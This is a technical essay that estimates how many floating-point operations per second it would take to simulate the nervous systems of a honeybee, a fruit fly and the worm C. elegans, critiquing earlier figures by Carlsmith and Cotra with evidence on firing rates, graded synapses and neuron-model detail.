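The recordings can show how much the estimate could change, though they don't give an average rate for the whole bee. If 5% of the Kenyon cells respond to each new odor, each responding cell fires four times, and the bee meets one new odor every second, then the average Kenyon cell fires 0.2 times per second. The four spikes and the one odor per second are guesses, but the result is within Carlsmith's human range and close to Shor's 0.3.

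The projection neurons and extrinsic neurons have little effect on the average firing rate because there are few of them. Strube-Bloss and colleagues give about 800 projection neurons for each antennal lobe and 400 extrinsic neurons for each mushroom body, or 2,400 in the whole brain. If these fire 25 times per second and all the others 0.2 times, the average over a million neurons is 0.26 times per second. If every neuron has the same number of synapses, the synapse term is 2.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s, slightly less than Shor's figure.

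The total depends mostly on the other 660,000 or so neurons, many of which process vision. If they average 5 spikes per second, the overall average is about 3.4 and the bee's total rises to 4.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If they fire as fast as the projection neurons, at about 25 spikes per second, the total is 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or about 14 times Shor's estimate. A sustained average of 25 seems too high, since the recordings behind it included odor puffs and may have favored active cells, but 5 seems plausible. The estimate also assumes that these neurons spike, but some insect neurons signal without spikes.

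Faster firing has less effect on the firing-decision term, because the model updates each neuron at every time-step whether or not it fires. The length of the time-step matters more. Carlsmith's low figure assumes one update every 10 milliseconds, which could be enough for some of what a bee does. Strube-Bloss and colleagues found that the extrinsic neurons distinguish odors best between 84 and 120 milliseconds after the odor begins, which leaves time for 8 to 12 updates. But Shulman's point about time scale applies here too. If a bee's neurons need updates twice as often as human neurons, the firing-decision term doubles.

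### The same calculation for the fruit fly

The fruit fly is a better test of the method in one respect, because researchers have counted its neurons and synapses. Under Shor's middle values, its 54.5 million synapses need 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s and the firing decisions of its 139,255 neurons need 1.4 × 10^9. The total is about 1.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s, roughly an eighth of the bee's. Including all 130 million synapses that the software detected, instead of only those between traced neurons, raises the fly's total by just 15%.

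| Assumptions | Honeybee, FLOP/s | Fruit fly, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Human parameters, all at the low end | 2 × 10^8 | 1.9 × 10^7 |
| Human parameters, middle values | 1.3 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| Middle values, but 5 spikes per second outside the Kenyon cells | 4.4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^9 |
| Middle values, but 25 spikes per second outside the Kenyon cells | 1.8 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^10 |
| Human parameters, all at the high end | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^11 |

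Using the table's faster rates for a fly is another assumption, because they come from the bee. The fly has only about 2,500 Kenyon cells on each side of its brain, which together make up less than 4% of its neurons. The evidence for sparse firing therefore covers much less of the fly's brain than of the bee's, and the fly's total depends even more on neurons outside the mushroom bodies. Even so, raising the rate of those outside neurons to 25 spikes per second multiplies the fly's total by about nine, a smaller factor than for the bee. The fly has fewer synapses per neuron, so firing decisions make up more of its total to begin with.

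### Energy and the human average

Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second reflects the human brain's energy limit more than how fast a neuron can fire. Individual neurons in mammals can fire more than 100 times per second. An average of 0.2 could mean that every neuron fires once every five seconds, or that 1% of them fire 20 times per second and the rest are silent. The energy limit lets us estimate the human average without knowing which is closer to the truth.

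The energy limit on average firing rates may be quite different in insects. By Lennie's calculation, as Carlsmith reports it, an average of 13 spikes per second in human neurons would take more energy than the entire body uses, so they can't all fire at the rates common among the bee's projection neurons. But that calculation uses the energy needed for a spike in a human brain, where an average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and some axons are very long. A fly's neuron has about 390 synapses and a short axon, so each spike should take less energy.

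As a rough illustration, if the energy a spike uses is proportional to the number of synapses it reaches, the energy that supports 0.16 spikes per second in a human neuron would support between 0.4 and 4 per second in a fly neuron. An insect could also use more or less energy per neuron than a human does, which would change the limit on its firing rate. Without a similar energy calculation for insects, the average firing rate has to come from recordings, which would need to include quiet neurons as well as easily detected ones, especially in the parts of the brain that process vision.

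## Neurons that signal without spikes

Most neurons in *C. elegans*, and the cells that handle the first stages of vision in flies, signal with graded potentials instead of spikes, so they have no firing rate to measure.

### How a graded potential releases transmitter

When light reaches a photoreceptor in a fly's eye, it sets off chemical reactions that open channels in the cell's membrane. Charge flows in and raises the voltage by an amount that depends on the brightness. This change spreads to the cell's synapses without a spike. There, a higher voltage opens more calcium channels, so calcium enters faster. This makes more vesicles, which are tiny packets of transmitter, fuse with the membrane each second and empty into the gap between cells.

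The photoreceptor releases the transmitter histamine, which opens chloride channels in the next neuron, a large monopolar cell (LMC), and lowers that cell's voltage. If the light dims, the photoreceptor's voltage falls, it releases less histamine, and the LMC's voltage rises again.

A spiking neuron releases most of its transmitter just after each spike, but a graded synapse can release it all the time. *Structural Organization of the Presynaptic Density at Identified Synapses* describes neurons behind the locust's simple eyes that release transmitter continually in darkness and need a steady supply of new vesicles to sustain this. Juusola, French and colleagues point out in *Information processing by graded-potential transmission through tonically active synapses* that each graded synapse has several release sites, probably because it uses vesicles so quickly.

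The spike-based formula's synapse term is zero for neurons that don't spike, which can't be right when their synapses are constantly active. One could count vesicles instead. In *Timing and Counting Precision in the Blowfly Visual System*, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek use how little noise the synapses between a blowfly's photoreceptors and an LMC add to estimate that each release site releases about 135 vesicles per second (for comparison, Carlsmith assumes 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at a human synapse). If vesicles are released at random, a synapse must release many of them to add so little noise. But release may be more regular, in which case fewer vesicles would be enough. A direct measurement at graded synapses in goldfish found only 23 per second.

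The rate of vesicle release follows the sending cell's voltage, so a model can multiply that voltage by a weight and add the result to the receiving cell's input instead of computing each vesicle. It has to repeat this whenever the voltage may have changed appreciably. The number of repeats per second takes the place of the firing rate in estimates of computation per second.

### Which of the worm's neurons spike

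For decades, biologists thought that no neuron in *C. elegans* fired spikes. *Biological Neurons Are Different From Neural Networks*, the abstract of a talk about a worm simulation, says the worm finds food, mates and avoids predators "despite a lack of action potentials".

Qiang Liu, Cori Bargmann and colleagues reported an exception in *C. elegans AWA Olfactory Neurons Fire Calcium-Mediated All-or-None Action Potentials* (2018). AWA, a type of neuron that detects smells, does fire spikes. According to Rockefeller University's *In tiny worms, researchers find spiking neurons—and clues about brain computation*, Liu was prepared to record from every neuron in the worm but found the spikes almost immediately. By changing the ions available to the cell and testing mutant worms, the team found that calcium entering through one kind of channel starts the spike and a potassium channel ends it.

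AWA usually responds to smells with graded changes in voltage rather than spikes. Liu saw spikes only when the stimulus grew stronger over time, as it would for a worm approaching the source. Researchers may have missed spikes in other neurons because they didn't present the right stimulus.

Researchers have since found more spiking cells. *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials* reports all-or-none spikes in AVL and DVB, two motor neurons that control the worm's regular defecation. A spike in AVL appears to travel along its axon and set off a precisely timed spike in DVB through a gap junction. Another type of neuron, RMD, produces all-or-none pulses when researchers inject current into it, but this doesn't show that RMD does so in normal life.

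Despite these discoveries, the spike-based estimate is still unsuitable for the worm. Stephen Larson, co-founder of the worm simulation project OpenWorm, says in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* that almost none of the worm's neurons spike, although important signaling takes place at their synapses. A count of spikes would cover a handful of cells and assign no synaptic computation to the rest. The spiking cells still matter because a model probably has to update them much more often than the non-spiking ones.

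### Information rates in the fly's eye

In neurons that don't spike, how quickly the graded signal changes and how noisy it is take the place of the firing rate. Researchers have measured both in flies' eyes and often summarize the results as an information rate in bits per second, which is how much a perfect observer could learn each second about the changing light from a cell's voltage.

To measure it, researchers have to separate signal from noise. In the blowfly recordings that de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek describe, a green light flickered in a random-looking pattern for two seconds. The researchers showed the same pattern many times while an electrode inside a cell recorded its voltage. They treated the average response as the signal, because the noise cancels out over many repeats, and subtracted it from each individual response to get the noise. They then compared the power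 of the two at every frequency. If S(f) is the power of the signal at frequency f, and N(f) is the power of the noise, the standard formula for the information rate is

bits per second = ∫ log₂(1 + S(f)/N(f)) df

The formula assumes that signal and noise both follow a bell curve. It gives a cell a high value if the cell's voltage signal is well above the noise over a wide range of frequencies.

Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and Simon Laughlin used this approach in 1996 to estimate that the synapses between a photoreceptor and an LMC can carry about 1,250 bits per second. They couldn't record from a photoreceptor and its own LMC at the same time in a living fly, so they measured the two kinds of cell separately and attributed the extra noise in the LMC to the synapses.

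Mansour, Takalo and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic high-frequency jumping synchronises vision to high-speed behaviour*, found much higher rates in the housefly. They recorded from 17 photoreceptors and 5 LMCs in flies with their heads held still, using both random light patterns, as in older experiments, and bright bursts like those a fly sees when it turns quickly. With the best bursts, photoreceptors carried about 1,200 to 2,500 bits per second and LMCs about 2,500 to 4,100. The random patterns gave rates two to three times lower. Each photoreceptor has tens of thousands of tiny units that catch light and need to recover after each response, and the dark intervals between bursts give them time to do so.

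An LMC can carry more information than a photoreceptor because it combines signals from six of them. When Mansour and colleagues connected only one photoreceptor to the LMC in their computer model, the advantage disappeared. The highest rate they measured came from a single male fly, so it better represents what a very good cell can do than what an average cell does.

Photoreceptor information rates also differ between fly species. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* reports about 1,000 bits per second for a blowfly's photoreceptor in daylight, but just over 200 for a fruit fly's smaller photoreceptor.

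Spiking neurons usually carry less information per second than graded ones. *The efficiency of sensory information coding by mechanoreceptor neurons* (1997) compares both kinds of signal in a spider's touch receptor. The graded voltage had a capacity of more than 2,000 bits per second, but only about 200 remained after the cell converted it into spikes. In *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses*, neurons that relay visual signals in the rat's brain carried an average of about 21 bits per second. Modeling graded neurons with a firing rate typical of human neurons would therefore probably leave out most of the information they transmit.

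These rates measure information transfer, not computation. A cable can carry billions of bits per second without doing any arithmetic. The rates are useful here because the same recordings show how often a model needs to update a synapse and how precise each update has to be.

### The time-step estimate

For neurons that signal continuously, the estimate becomes

FLOP/s = synapses × updates per second × FLOP per update

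The number of updates depends on the signal's bandwidth, meaning the highest frequency at which it is still stronger than the noise. A signal with no frequencies above B can be reconstructed from 2B samples per second. A housefly photoreceptor has a bandwidth of up to about 440 Hz, so a model would need about 880 updates per second. An LMC has a bandwidth of about 1,000 Hz and would need about 2,000 updates per second. For photoreceptors responding to the same slow bursts of light, Mansour and colleagues report a bandwidth of about 72 Hz in the fruit fly and about 308 Hz in the housefly, so about 144 updates per second might be enough for a fruit fly photoreceptor.

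Noise limits how precise each update needs to be. At 2,500 bits per second and 880 updates per second, each update carries only about 2.8 bits, or about 2 bits for the best LMC. These are averages over all frequencies, and the signal is much clearer at some than at others. But even where the photoreceptor's signal is 2,000 times as strong as the noise, a sample carries only about 5.5 bits. Eight-bit numbers should therefore be precise enough, as Carlsmith guessed for human synapses. With lower precision, each operation takes fewer resources on suitable hardware, but the number of operations stays the same.

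The simplest update takes two FLOP, one to multiply the voltage by the synapse's weight and one to add the result to the receiving cell's total. Many processors do both in one step, so it's reasonable to count them as one operation. Evidence from a later stage of the fly's visual system supports a model this simple. *Transfer of visual motion information via graded synapses operates linearly* (2001) found that, over the range of activity that real visual stimuli produce, the receiving neuron's response was on average proportional to the change in the sending neuron. The main exception was that the response can't go below zero. Including that limit in the model takes one more operation.

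Photoreceptor synapses are more complicated. *Transfer of graded potentials at the photoreceptor-interneuron synapse* (1995) reports that the timing of histamine release changes with the photoreceptor's average voltage. When De Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek switched the light between bright and dim every tenth of a second, the synapse amplified small signals about 2.5 times in the bright phase and about 7 times in the dim one. A model of such a synapse has to keep adjusting the weight, and 10 FLOP per update should cover that.

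Counting each contact separately can make the method's estimate far higher than necessary. An average photoreceptor makes about 220 contacts with an LMC, so six photoreceptors make about 1,320. At 2,000 updates per second and one FLOP per contact per update, these need 2.6 million FLOP/s. But all 220 contacts from one photoreceptor follow the same voltage, so a modeler could replace them with a single connection that has a larger weight. The six resulting connections need 12,000 FLOP/s. The same shortcut works for spiking neurons that share several synapses, so it isn't a reason to prefer one method over the other.

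Graded signals could also raise the insect estimates. If a tenth of the fruit fly's 54.5 million synapses are graded and each needs 144 updates per second, at 1 to 10 FLOP per update, they would take between 8 × 10^8 and 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The spike-based estimate for the whole brain was 1.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The one-tenth is only an illustration, but a small share of graded synapses could account for much of an insect's total.

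### The worm's 7,500 synapses

For the worm, a broad starting range is 10 to 1,000 updates per second at each synapse and 1 to 10 FLOP per update. With 7,500 synapses, that gives between 7.5 × 10^4 and 7.5 × 10^7 FLOP/s. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to update each neuron's own voltage, which is small in a simple model but could exceed the synaptic computation in a detailed one such as the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

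The worm's sensory signals suggest that the top of the range is too high. *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state* reports that when the AWA pair of smell neurons detects a strong smell, its calcium rises rapidly and then falls within 10 seconds. In *Calcium dynamics regulating the timing of decision-making in C. elegans*, another pair, AWB, became steadily more active over 90 seconds as a repellent smell grew weaker. Ten updates per second would provide 100 samples of the AWA response and 900 of the AWB response, which seems more than enough.

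Calcium indicators respond slowly, so the voltage could be changing faster than the calcium signal does. Smell is also probably one of the worm's slower senses, and the neurons that coordinate its muscles may need more frequent updates. A hundred updates per second seems a reasonable upper figure for most of the worm's synapses. A rate of 1,000 would make them about as fast as the photoreceptors of a housefly, which reacts to what it sees within about 13 to 20 milliseconds.

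Spiking neurons need more frequent updates because a spike is brief, and simple spiking models often use a thousand steps per second. Suppose that only the two AWA neurons, AVL and DVB need this many, and that each has 25 synapses, roughly the worm's average. Their 100 synapses would need 100,000 updates per second in total, while the other 7,400, at 10 updates per second each, would need 74,000. A few more spiking neurons could noticeably raise the low end of the estimate, but they would have little effect if the other synapses each need 100 updates per second.

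With 10 to 100 updates per second, the range narrows to between 7.5 × 10^4 and 7.5 × 10^6 FLOP/s, with a midpoint of 7.5 × 10^5 on a logarithmic scale. Some simulation methods need shorter time steps than the signals require, because their errors grow if a step is too long compared with the fastest process in the cell. A particular simulation could therefore need more computation than this range, but that would not be evidence that the worm's performance requires it.

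### Where 10,000 FLOP/s comes from

Cotra's figure of 10,000 FLOP per second is below this entire range. She gives no calculation, but the figure works out to about 1.3 FLOP per second for each of the 7,500 synapses in her footnote, so she may have assumed one per synapse and rounded up.

About one FLOP per synapse per second would be consistent with the rest of her report. Her estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain, divided among 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, comes to 1 to 10 FLOP/s per synapse. She also compares synapses to the parameters, or adjustable numbers, of an AI model. She assumes that an advanced model would use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs and would run 0.1 to 10 times per second, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She bases the run rate partly on how often human synapses receive spikes. If she reasoned the same way about the worm, she applied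 a human firing rate to neurons that mostly don't fire.

The figure of 10,000 FLOP/s could still be right, but only if a program can match the worm's behavior with an average of about one simple operation per synapse per second. One update per second might be enough for a smell response that builds over 90 seconds, but probably not for the muscles of a moving worm, and certainly not for spikes. A program could save operations by updating only the synapses whose inputs have changed. If the inputs to a tenth of the synapses change at any given moment, updating those ten times per second takes as many operations as updating every synapse once per second, although checking for changes also takes operations. Merging the contacts between each pair of neurons would reduce the total further.

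The program also doesn't have to copy the worm's wiring. Larson told Carlsmith that a very simple neural network can reproduce forward crawling but needs retraining before it can crawl backward. He thought the worm's neurons might not do a very large amount of computation that matters for behavior. He also doubted that very simplified neuron models could describe how the worm processes information, and preferred to use the most conservative estimates until someone shows that a simplification works.

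10,000 FLOP/s looks about 10 to 1,000 times too low for a model that follows the worm's wiring and updates all its synapses regularly. A more efficient program could close some or all of that gap, but nobody has written one. Cotra's probability distribution for the evolution anchor does include uncertainty about how much computation a nematode does.

### Gap junctions and neuropeptides

A model also has to update gap junctions at every time-step. The current through a junction is the voltage difference between the two cells multiplied by the junction's conductance. Calculating it takes one subtraction and one multiplication, and adding it to one cell and subtracting it from the other takes two more operations. A thousand gap junctions, to use a round number, would need 4 × 10^5 FLOP/s at 100 updates per second. Cotra doesn't say whether her 7,500 synapses include gap junctions.

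Gap junctions add little to the total computation, but a model probably can't omit them. The neuron AVL seems to rely on one to trigger the neuron DVB. *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state* found that AIA, which receives signals from several sensory neurons, responds reliably only when several of them are active together. It also found that both chemical synapses and gap junctions contribute to this.

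Larson raises a more serious possibility, that gap junctions make a network's behavior strongly non-linear and close to chaotic. Such systems tend to take more computation to simulate, because small errors grow quickly. That would make it hard to predict the exact voltages of one particular worm. It matters less under Carlsmith's definition, which only requires the model to do what a worm does, since even two real worms in the same dish won't have identical voltages.

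Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that can drift from the neuron that releases them to cells it has no synapse with, so wiring diagrams and synapse counts leave out these routes. The worm's 302 neurons form about 91,000 possible sender-receiver pairs. If every neuron could signal to every other one, and a model updated each pair once per second with one FLOP, simulating neuropeptide signaling would take about 9 × 10^4 FLOP/s. This is probably an overestimate, since most neurons won't respond to most others, although some pairs could use more than one peptide. Tracking the concentration of each peptide, instead of every pair of cells, would probably take less compute.

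Neuropeptides also change how the rest of the network behaves. Larson notes that chemical signals of this general kind can change a circuit's entire input-output relationship. A model can represent such a change by adjusting its synaptic weights. Adjusting all 7,500 weights once per second takes at least 7,500 FLOP/s, which is small compared with the time-step estimate but three-quarters of Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s.

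The table adds the three kinds of signal together. For chemical synapses, its low, middle and high columns use 10, 30 and 1,000 updates per second, with 1, 3 and 10 FLOP per update. Gap junctions have the same update rates but take 4 FLOP per update in every column. Neuropeptides are assumed to take 0.1, 1 and 10 FLOP per second.

| Signal in the worm | Connections | Low, FLOP/s | Middle, FLOP/s | High, FLOP/s |
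|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 7,500 | 7.5 × 10^4 | 7 × 10^5 | 7.5 × 10^7 |
| Gap junctions | 1,000 (assumed) | 4 × 10^4 | 1.2 × 10^5 | 4 × 10^6 |
| Neuropeptides | 91,000 (every pair) | 9 × 10^3 | 9 × 10^4 | 9 × 10^5 |
| Total | | 1.2 × 10^5 | 9 × 10^5 | 8 × 10^7 |

In the middle column, gap junctions and neuropeptides together add about 30% to the computation for chemical synapses. The uncertainty about how often a model needs to update the synapses matters much more, since it alone changes the total by a factor of ten or more.

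## How detailed the model of each neuron must be

The middle estimate for the worm, about 10^6 FLOP/s, still leaves out the computation needed to update each neuron's voltage. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) considers how much computation it would take to simulate the nervous systems of evolutionary history. The answer depends on the neuron model, and the models it considers range from about 1 to about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron.

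### Four levels of model

By their estimate, an extremely simple neuron model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1,200,000. Dividing the neuron into many connected compartments multiplies the computation by another 1,000 to 10,000. Models that represent whole groups of neurons take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the extremely simple neuron models.

Shulman and Bostrom credit all of these figures to the 2008 brain emulation roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute. The roadmap's operation counts for single neurons come from Izhikevich (2004), *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* Izhikevich wrote each model as equations for how fast its variables change, advanced them in fixed time steps, and counted the operations needed to simulate one millisecond.

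The model on his list that needs the least computation, integrate-and-fire, has a single variable, the voltage. Inputs raise or lower it, it leaks back toward a resting value, and the neuron fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. Each one-millisecond step takes four arithmetic operations and a comparison, which comes to 5,000 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 1,000 is a fifth of that, so they presumably rounded down or allowed one operation per millisecond.

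A Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates how many of the membrane's sodium and potassium channels are open, and from that the current through them. It has four equations containing exponentials. Izhikevich counted 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, assuming ten for each exponential.

Both models use one voltage for the whole neuron, although in a real cell the voltage at the tip of a dendrite can differ from the voltage at the cell body. A compartment model divides the cell into short pieces, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the current between neighboring pieces. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that each piece takes as much computation as a whole Hodgkin-Huxley neuron. They estimate the number of pieces roughly from the number of synapses, which gives about 10^4 pieces for a human neuron and explains the extra three to four orders of magnitude.

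A population model has one activity level for each group of similar neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's version for the human brain has 10^8 populations of about a thousand neurons each and updates them 100 times per second.

One row of the roadmap's table of human-brain estimates multiplies 10^15 compartments by 1,200 FLOP/s, but Izhikevich's figure is 1,200 floating-point operations per millisecond. The row's total of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s is therefore a thousand times too low.

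The difference in computation between simple and detailed neuron models may also be smaller than Izhikevich's count suggests. By that count, his two-variable spiking model takes about 90 times fewer operations than Hodgkin-Huxley. But Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how short the time steps must be for accurate results, and concluded that these two models then need about the same amount of computation. Integrate-and-fire still needed the least. The length of the time step can evidently matter as much as the choice of equations. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, list the idea that Hodgkin-Huxley needs a prohibitive amount of computation among claims that researchers had widely accepted for more than a decade.

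### The levels applied to 302 neurons

The table multiplies these amounts of computation per neuron by the number of neurons in a worm and in a fruit fly. Compartment models have two rows, one using the number of compartments in a human neuron and the other using one compartment for each of the animal's own synapses.

| Model | FLOP/s per neuron | Worm, FLOP/s | Fruit fly, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
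| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 300 to 3,000 | 1.4 × 10^5 to 1.4 × 10^6 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^5 | 1.4 × 10^8 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 3.6 × 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| One compartment per synapse | 3 × 10^7 (worm), 4.7 × 10^8 (fly) | 9 × 10^9 | 6.5 × 10^13 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 3.6 × 10^11 to 3.6 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^15 |

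Sandberg and Bostrom note that Izhikevich's counts include only a current into the cell body, not dendrites or synapses. The rows for very simple and Hodgkin-Huxley neurons must therefore be added to the computation for synapses. A very simple model would raise the worm's middle estimate by about a third, and a Hodgkin-Huxley model would make it about 400 times as large. Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s is 33 FLOP/s per neuron, too little to run even the very simple model.

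The largest worm figure, about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, is hard to defend. It assumes as many compartments in a worm neuron as in a human neuron, although a worm neuron has only about 25 synapses. By Sandberg and Bostrom's rule, a worm neuron would need about 25 compartments, for a total of 9 × 10^9 FLOP/s. They also put the finest compartments in heavily branched neurons at about 10 micrometers. At that size, even a fiber running the full length of an adult worm, about a millimeter, would need only about 100 compartments. With 100 compartments in every neuron, the total would be 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s.

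The Hodgkin-Huxley figure may be too high as well. A model needs very short time steps partly to trace the shape of a spike, and most worm neurons don't spike. With steps of one millisecond, the same equations would take 120,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3.6 × 10^7 for the worm. Steps that long may be too long to model some ion channels accurately, since some open within a tenth of a millisecond.

Models that average over groups of a thousand similar neurons can't be right for the worm as a whole, because it has no such groups. Many of its neurons come in pairs, like the two AWA cells.

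### Larson's case for detail

Larson's doubts about very simple neuron models come from his work on OpenWorm, which uses roughly Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. In Open Philanthropy's notes of his conversations with Carlsmith, he says no model yet captures even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Retraining the simple crawling network can make it go backward, but nobody knows whether it would reverse as often as a real worm, or for the same reasons. The worm has evolved to cope with a very wide range of conditions, and any of the intricate mechanisms in its cells might matter in some of them.

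Larson's list of those mechanisms includes gap junctions, chemical modulators, temperature, acidity and the mix of proteins in a cell, which might store memories. Anything that affects a neuron's voltage is a candidate, because in a strongly non-linear system a small difference in one cell can spread to many others. He suspects that neuroscientists emphasize spikes and synapses partly because those are easier to measure. He therefore prefers conservative estimates and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to simplify.

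OpenWorm includes as much complexity as it thinks necessary, and hopes first to match the worm's behavior across many conditions and then to simplify the model in a principled way. Of the several levels of detail described in *DD002* (2026), its design document for the simulated nervous system, the default is a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with graded synapses. The team rejected integrate-and-fire neurons for anything but testing the wiring, because they produce all-or-none spikes. It also rejected multi-compartment models of all 302 neurons, which would take too much computation and need data on cell shape that don't exist for every neuron.

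Carlsmith argued the opposite to Larson, pointing out that fairly small artificial networks can learn to run through simulated environments or wrestle. If so few artificial neurons can control a complicated body, controlling a worm's body shouldn't require very elaborate ones. People have long used simple networks to control simulated worm bodies, and the 2008 roadmap cites an example from 2005. In response to Carlsmith, Larson allowed that the worm's neurons might not do much computation that matters for behavior.

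OpenWorm's own results offer some support for this reply. In a 2018 study that the design document describes, 39 simulated neurons produced waves of muscle activity traveling from head to tail, as in forward crawling. But these were Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and the researchers supplied the rhythm by injecting regular pulses of current into two of them and stimulating the head muscles directly. The result shows that a small circuit can pass a crawling rhythm along the body, but not how simple its neurons can be.

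Some of the detail in such a model is also assumed rather than measured. In OpenWorm's default model, all 302 neurons share the same four types of ion channel, with properties borrowed from a model of muscle, and every chemical synapse has the same strength. OpenWorm lists these as known approximations. Until someone measures the real values, the extra equations may not make the neurons much more realistic.

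Larson's goal is also stricter than Carlsmith's definition. The goal of OpenWorm is for what happens inside the simulated worm to correspond to measurements of the real nervous system. Some of that detail would be unnecessary for matching behavior alone, although nobody has shown that a simple model can match the worm's behavior in all conditions.

Larson's rule about the burden of proof suits someone who must be sure that a computer is fast enough. It is less suitable for estimating how much computation all the world's nematodes do, because a worst-case figure for each worm would make the total too high.

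Some of the processes on his list would also take little computation to include because they are slow. Gene expression changes over minutes to hours. A worm has about 20,000 genes, so updating the activity of every gene in every neuron once a minute would take about 10^5 FLOP/s at one FLOP per gene. Modeling how the genes affect one another would take more, but reaching the Hodgkin-Huxley figure would require thousands of operations per gene. Fast processes inside each cell are a bigger concern.

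### A single neuron as a deep network

The best-known evidence that a single neuron can perform complex computations comes from mammals. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, includes a study that he published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cortical neuron from the pattern of spikes arriving at its synapses. An accurate fit required a network with five to eight layers. This suggests that one cortical neuron performs a computation that would take many artificial neurons, each of which typically applies a simple function to a weighted sum of its inputs.

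Beniaguev attributes the complexity to the shape of the dendrites and to NMDA receptors, which sit at the cell's excitatory synapses. An NMDA receptor passes more current when the membrane around it is already active. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell, and their timing matters too.

The network was fitted to a simulation, and Carlsmith warns in his report that nobody really knows how good such detailed models are. Researchers can rarely measure the pattern of inputs across a living neuron's dendrites, so it's hard to check the simulation under realistic conditions. The fit shows that a deep network is enough to reproduce the simulated cell, but a program that needs less computation might do the same. The fit also doesn't show how much of the cell's complexity the brain uses.

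Beniaguev's other work suggests that some of the extra ability may require little extra computation. He and his colleagues gave a simple integrate-and-fire neuron several contacts from each incoming axon and the delays that dendrites introduce. With these additions and a simple learning rule, the neuron could respond to particular patterns of input with precisely timed spikes. The shortcut of merging all the contacts between two cells into one is safe if the contacts have the same effect, but contacts at different places on a long dendrite can act with different delays.

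Because a worm neuron has so few synapses, its dendrites have far fewer combinations of inputs to distinguish than a human neuron's do. A typical fruit fly neuron falls in between.

### Computation inside fly neurons

Simulations show that the placement of ion channels within an insect neuron can determine whether and when it spikes. In *Distribution and voltage dependence of ion channels shape single-neuron computations*, Vieira, Deistler and colleagues (2026) built a compartment model of T5, a motion-sensitive cell in the fruit fly's visual system, with sodium channels only in its axon. The model fired spikes in response to current in its dendrites. When they spread the same total sodium conductance evenly over the cell, it did not fire. Adjusting the total restored spiking, but the spikes came at the wrong times and there were extra ones.

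T5 cells and the closely related T4 cells probably don't spike. Vieira and colleagues mapped the channels in these cells and measured how each type of channel behaves in cultured fly cells. They found that the sodium channel opens and shuts off over almost the same range of voltages, which leaves a small current flowing between about −60 and −30 millivolts. In their model of the circuit, this current amplifies strong signals more than weak ones, so the cell responds more selectively to motion in its preferred direction.

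This is good evidence against modeling these cells as plain weighted sums, but weaker evidence that they need a model that takes much more computation. A curve relating input to output can describe how they amplify strong signals more than weak ones, and a modeler could probably add such a curve to a one-compartment neuron for a few FLOP per update. Someone would have to fit this simpler model to find out whether it is adequate.

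In other fly cells, the shape of the dendrites matters but seems to add little computation. In *Non-uniform weighting of local motion inputs underlies dendritic computation in the fly*, Dan, Hopp and colleagues (2018) reconstructed large motion-sensitive neurons in the blowfly and modeled their dendrites as passive cables. Some branches influenced the axon much more than others. Weighting each branch's response by its influence and adding the results closely reproduced the response in the axon. The researchers needed a detailed model to find the weights, but a simple neuron model can compute the weighted sum.

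Some fly neurons do several computations at once. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* cites work showing that a neuron called CT1 computes largely independently in each of its branches. PEN2 neurons respond entirely differently in two regions of the brain. But the optic lobes, which hold more than half of the fly's neurons, contain repeated columns that process neighboring points in the image. The same article says that neurons confined to one column probably perform only one computation each, so cells like CT1 may be exceptions.

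Other insects have neurons that keep their inputs separate. *Dendritic Ca2+ dynamics and multimodal processing in a cricket antennal interneuron* describes a neuron that receives different kinds of sensory input in different regions of its dendrites. These regions have separate calcium signals, which could support local computation. Nobody yet knows the neuron's function.

A few compartments per neuron may capture most of this. *The cellular architecture of memory modules in Drosophila supports stochastic input integration* cites an earlier modeling study of fly neurons in which the voltage varied much less within the dendrites than between the dendrites and the cell body. If that is typical, one compartment could represent a whole dendritic tree. Simulating the fly with three Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron would take 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about a hundredth of what it would take with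 one compartment per synapse.

### Why it matters more with few neurons

A model of a large brain can get individual neurons slightly wrong and still get the average of a thousand similar cells right. A model of a worm can't rely on averages to the same extent. The worm has only two AWA neurons, for example, and a model that leaves out something important about AWA will get both wrong in the same way.

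An animal with few neurons may also need each one to do several jobs. The worm has only 302 neurons with which to find food, avoid danger and mate, and its AWA neurons use both graded signals and spikes. A simple model might reproduce one of a neuron's jobs well but fail at the others.

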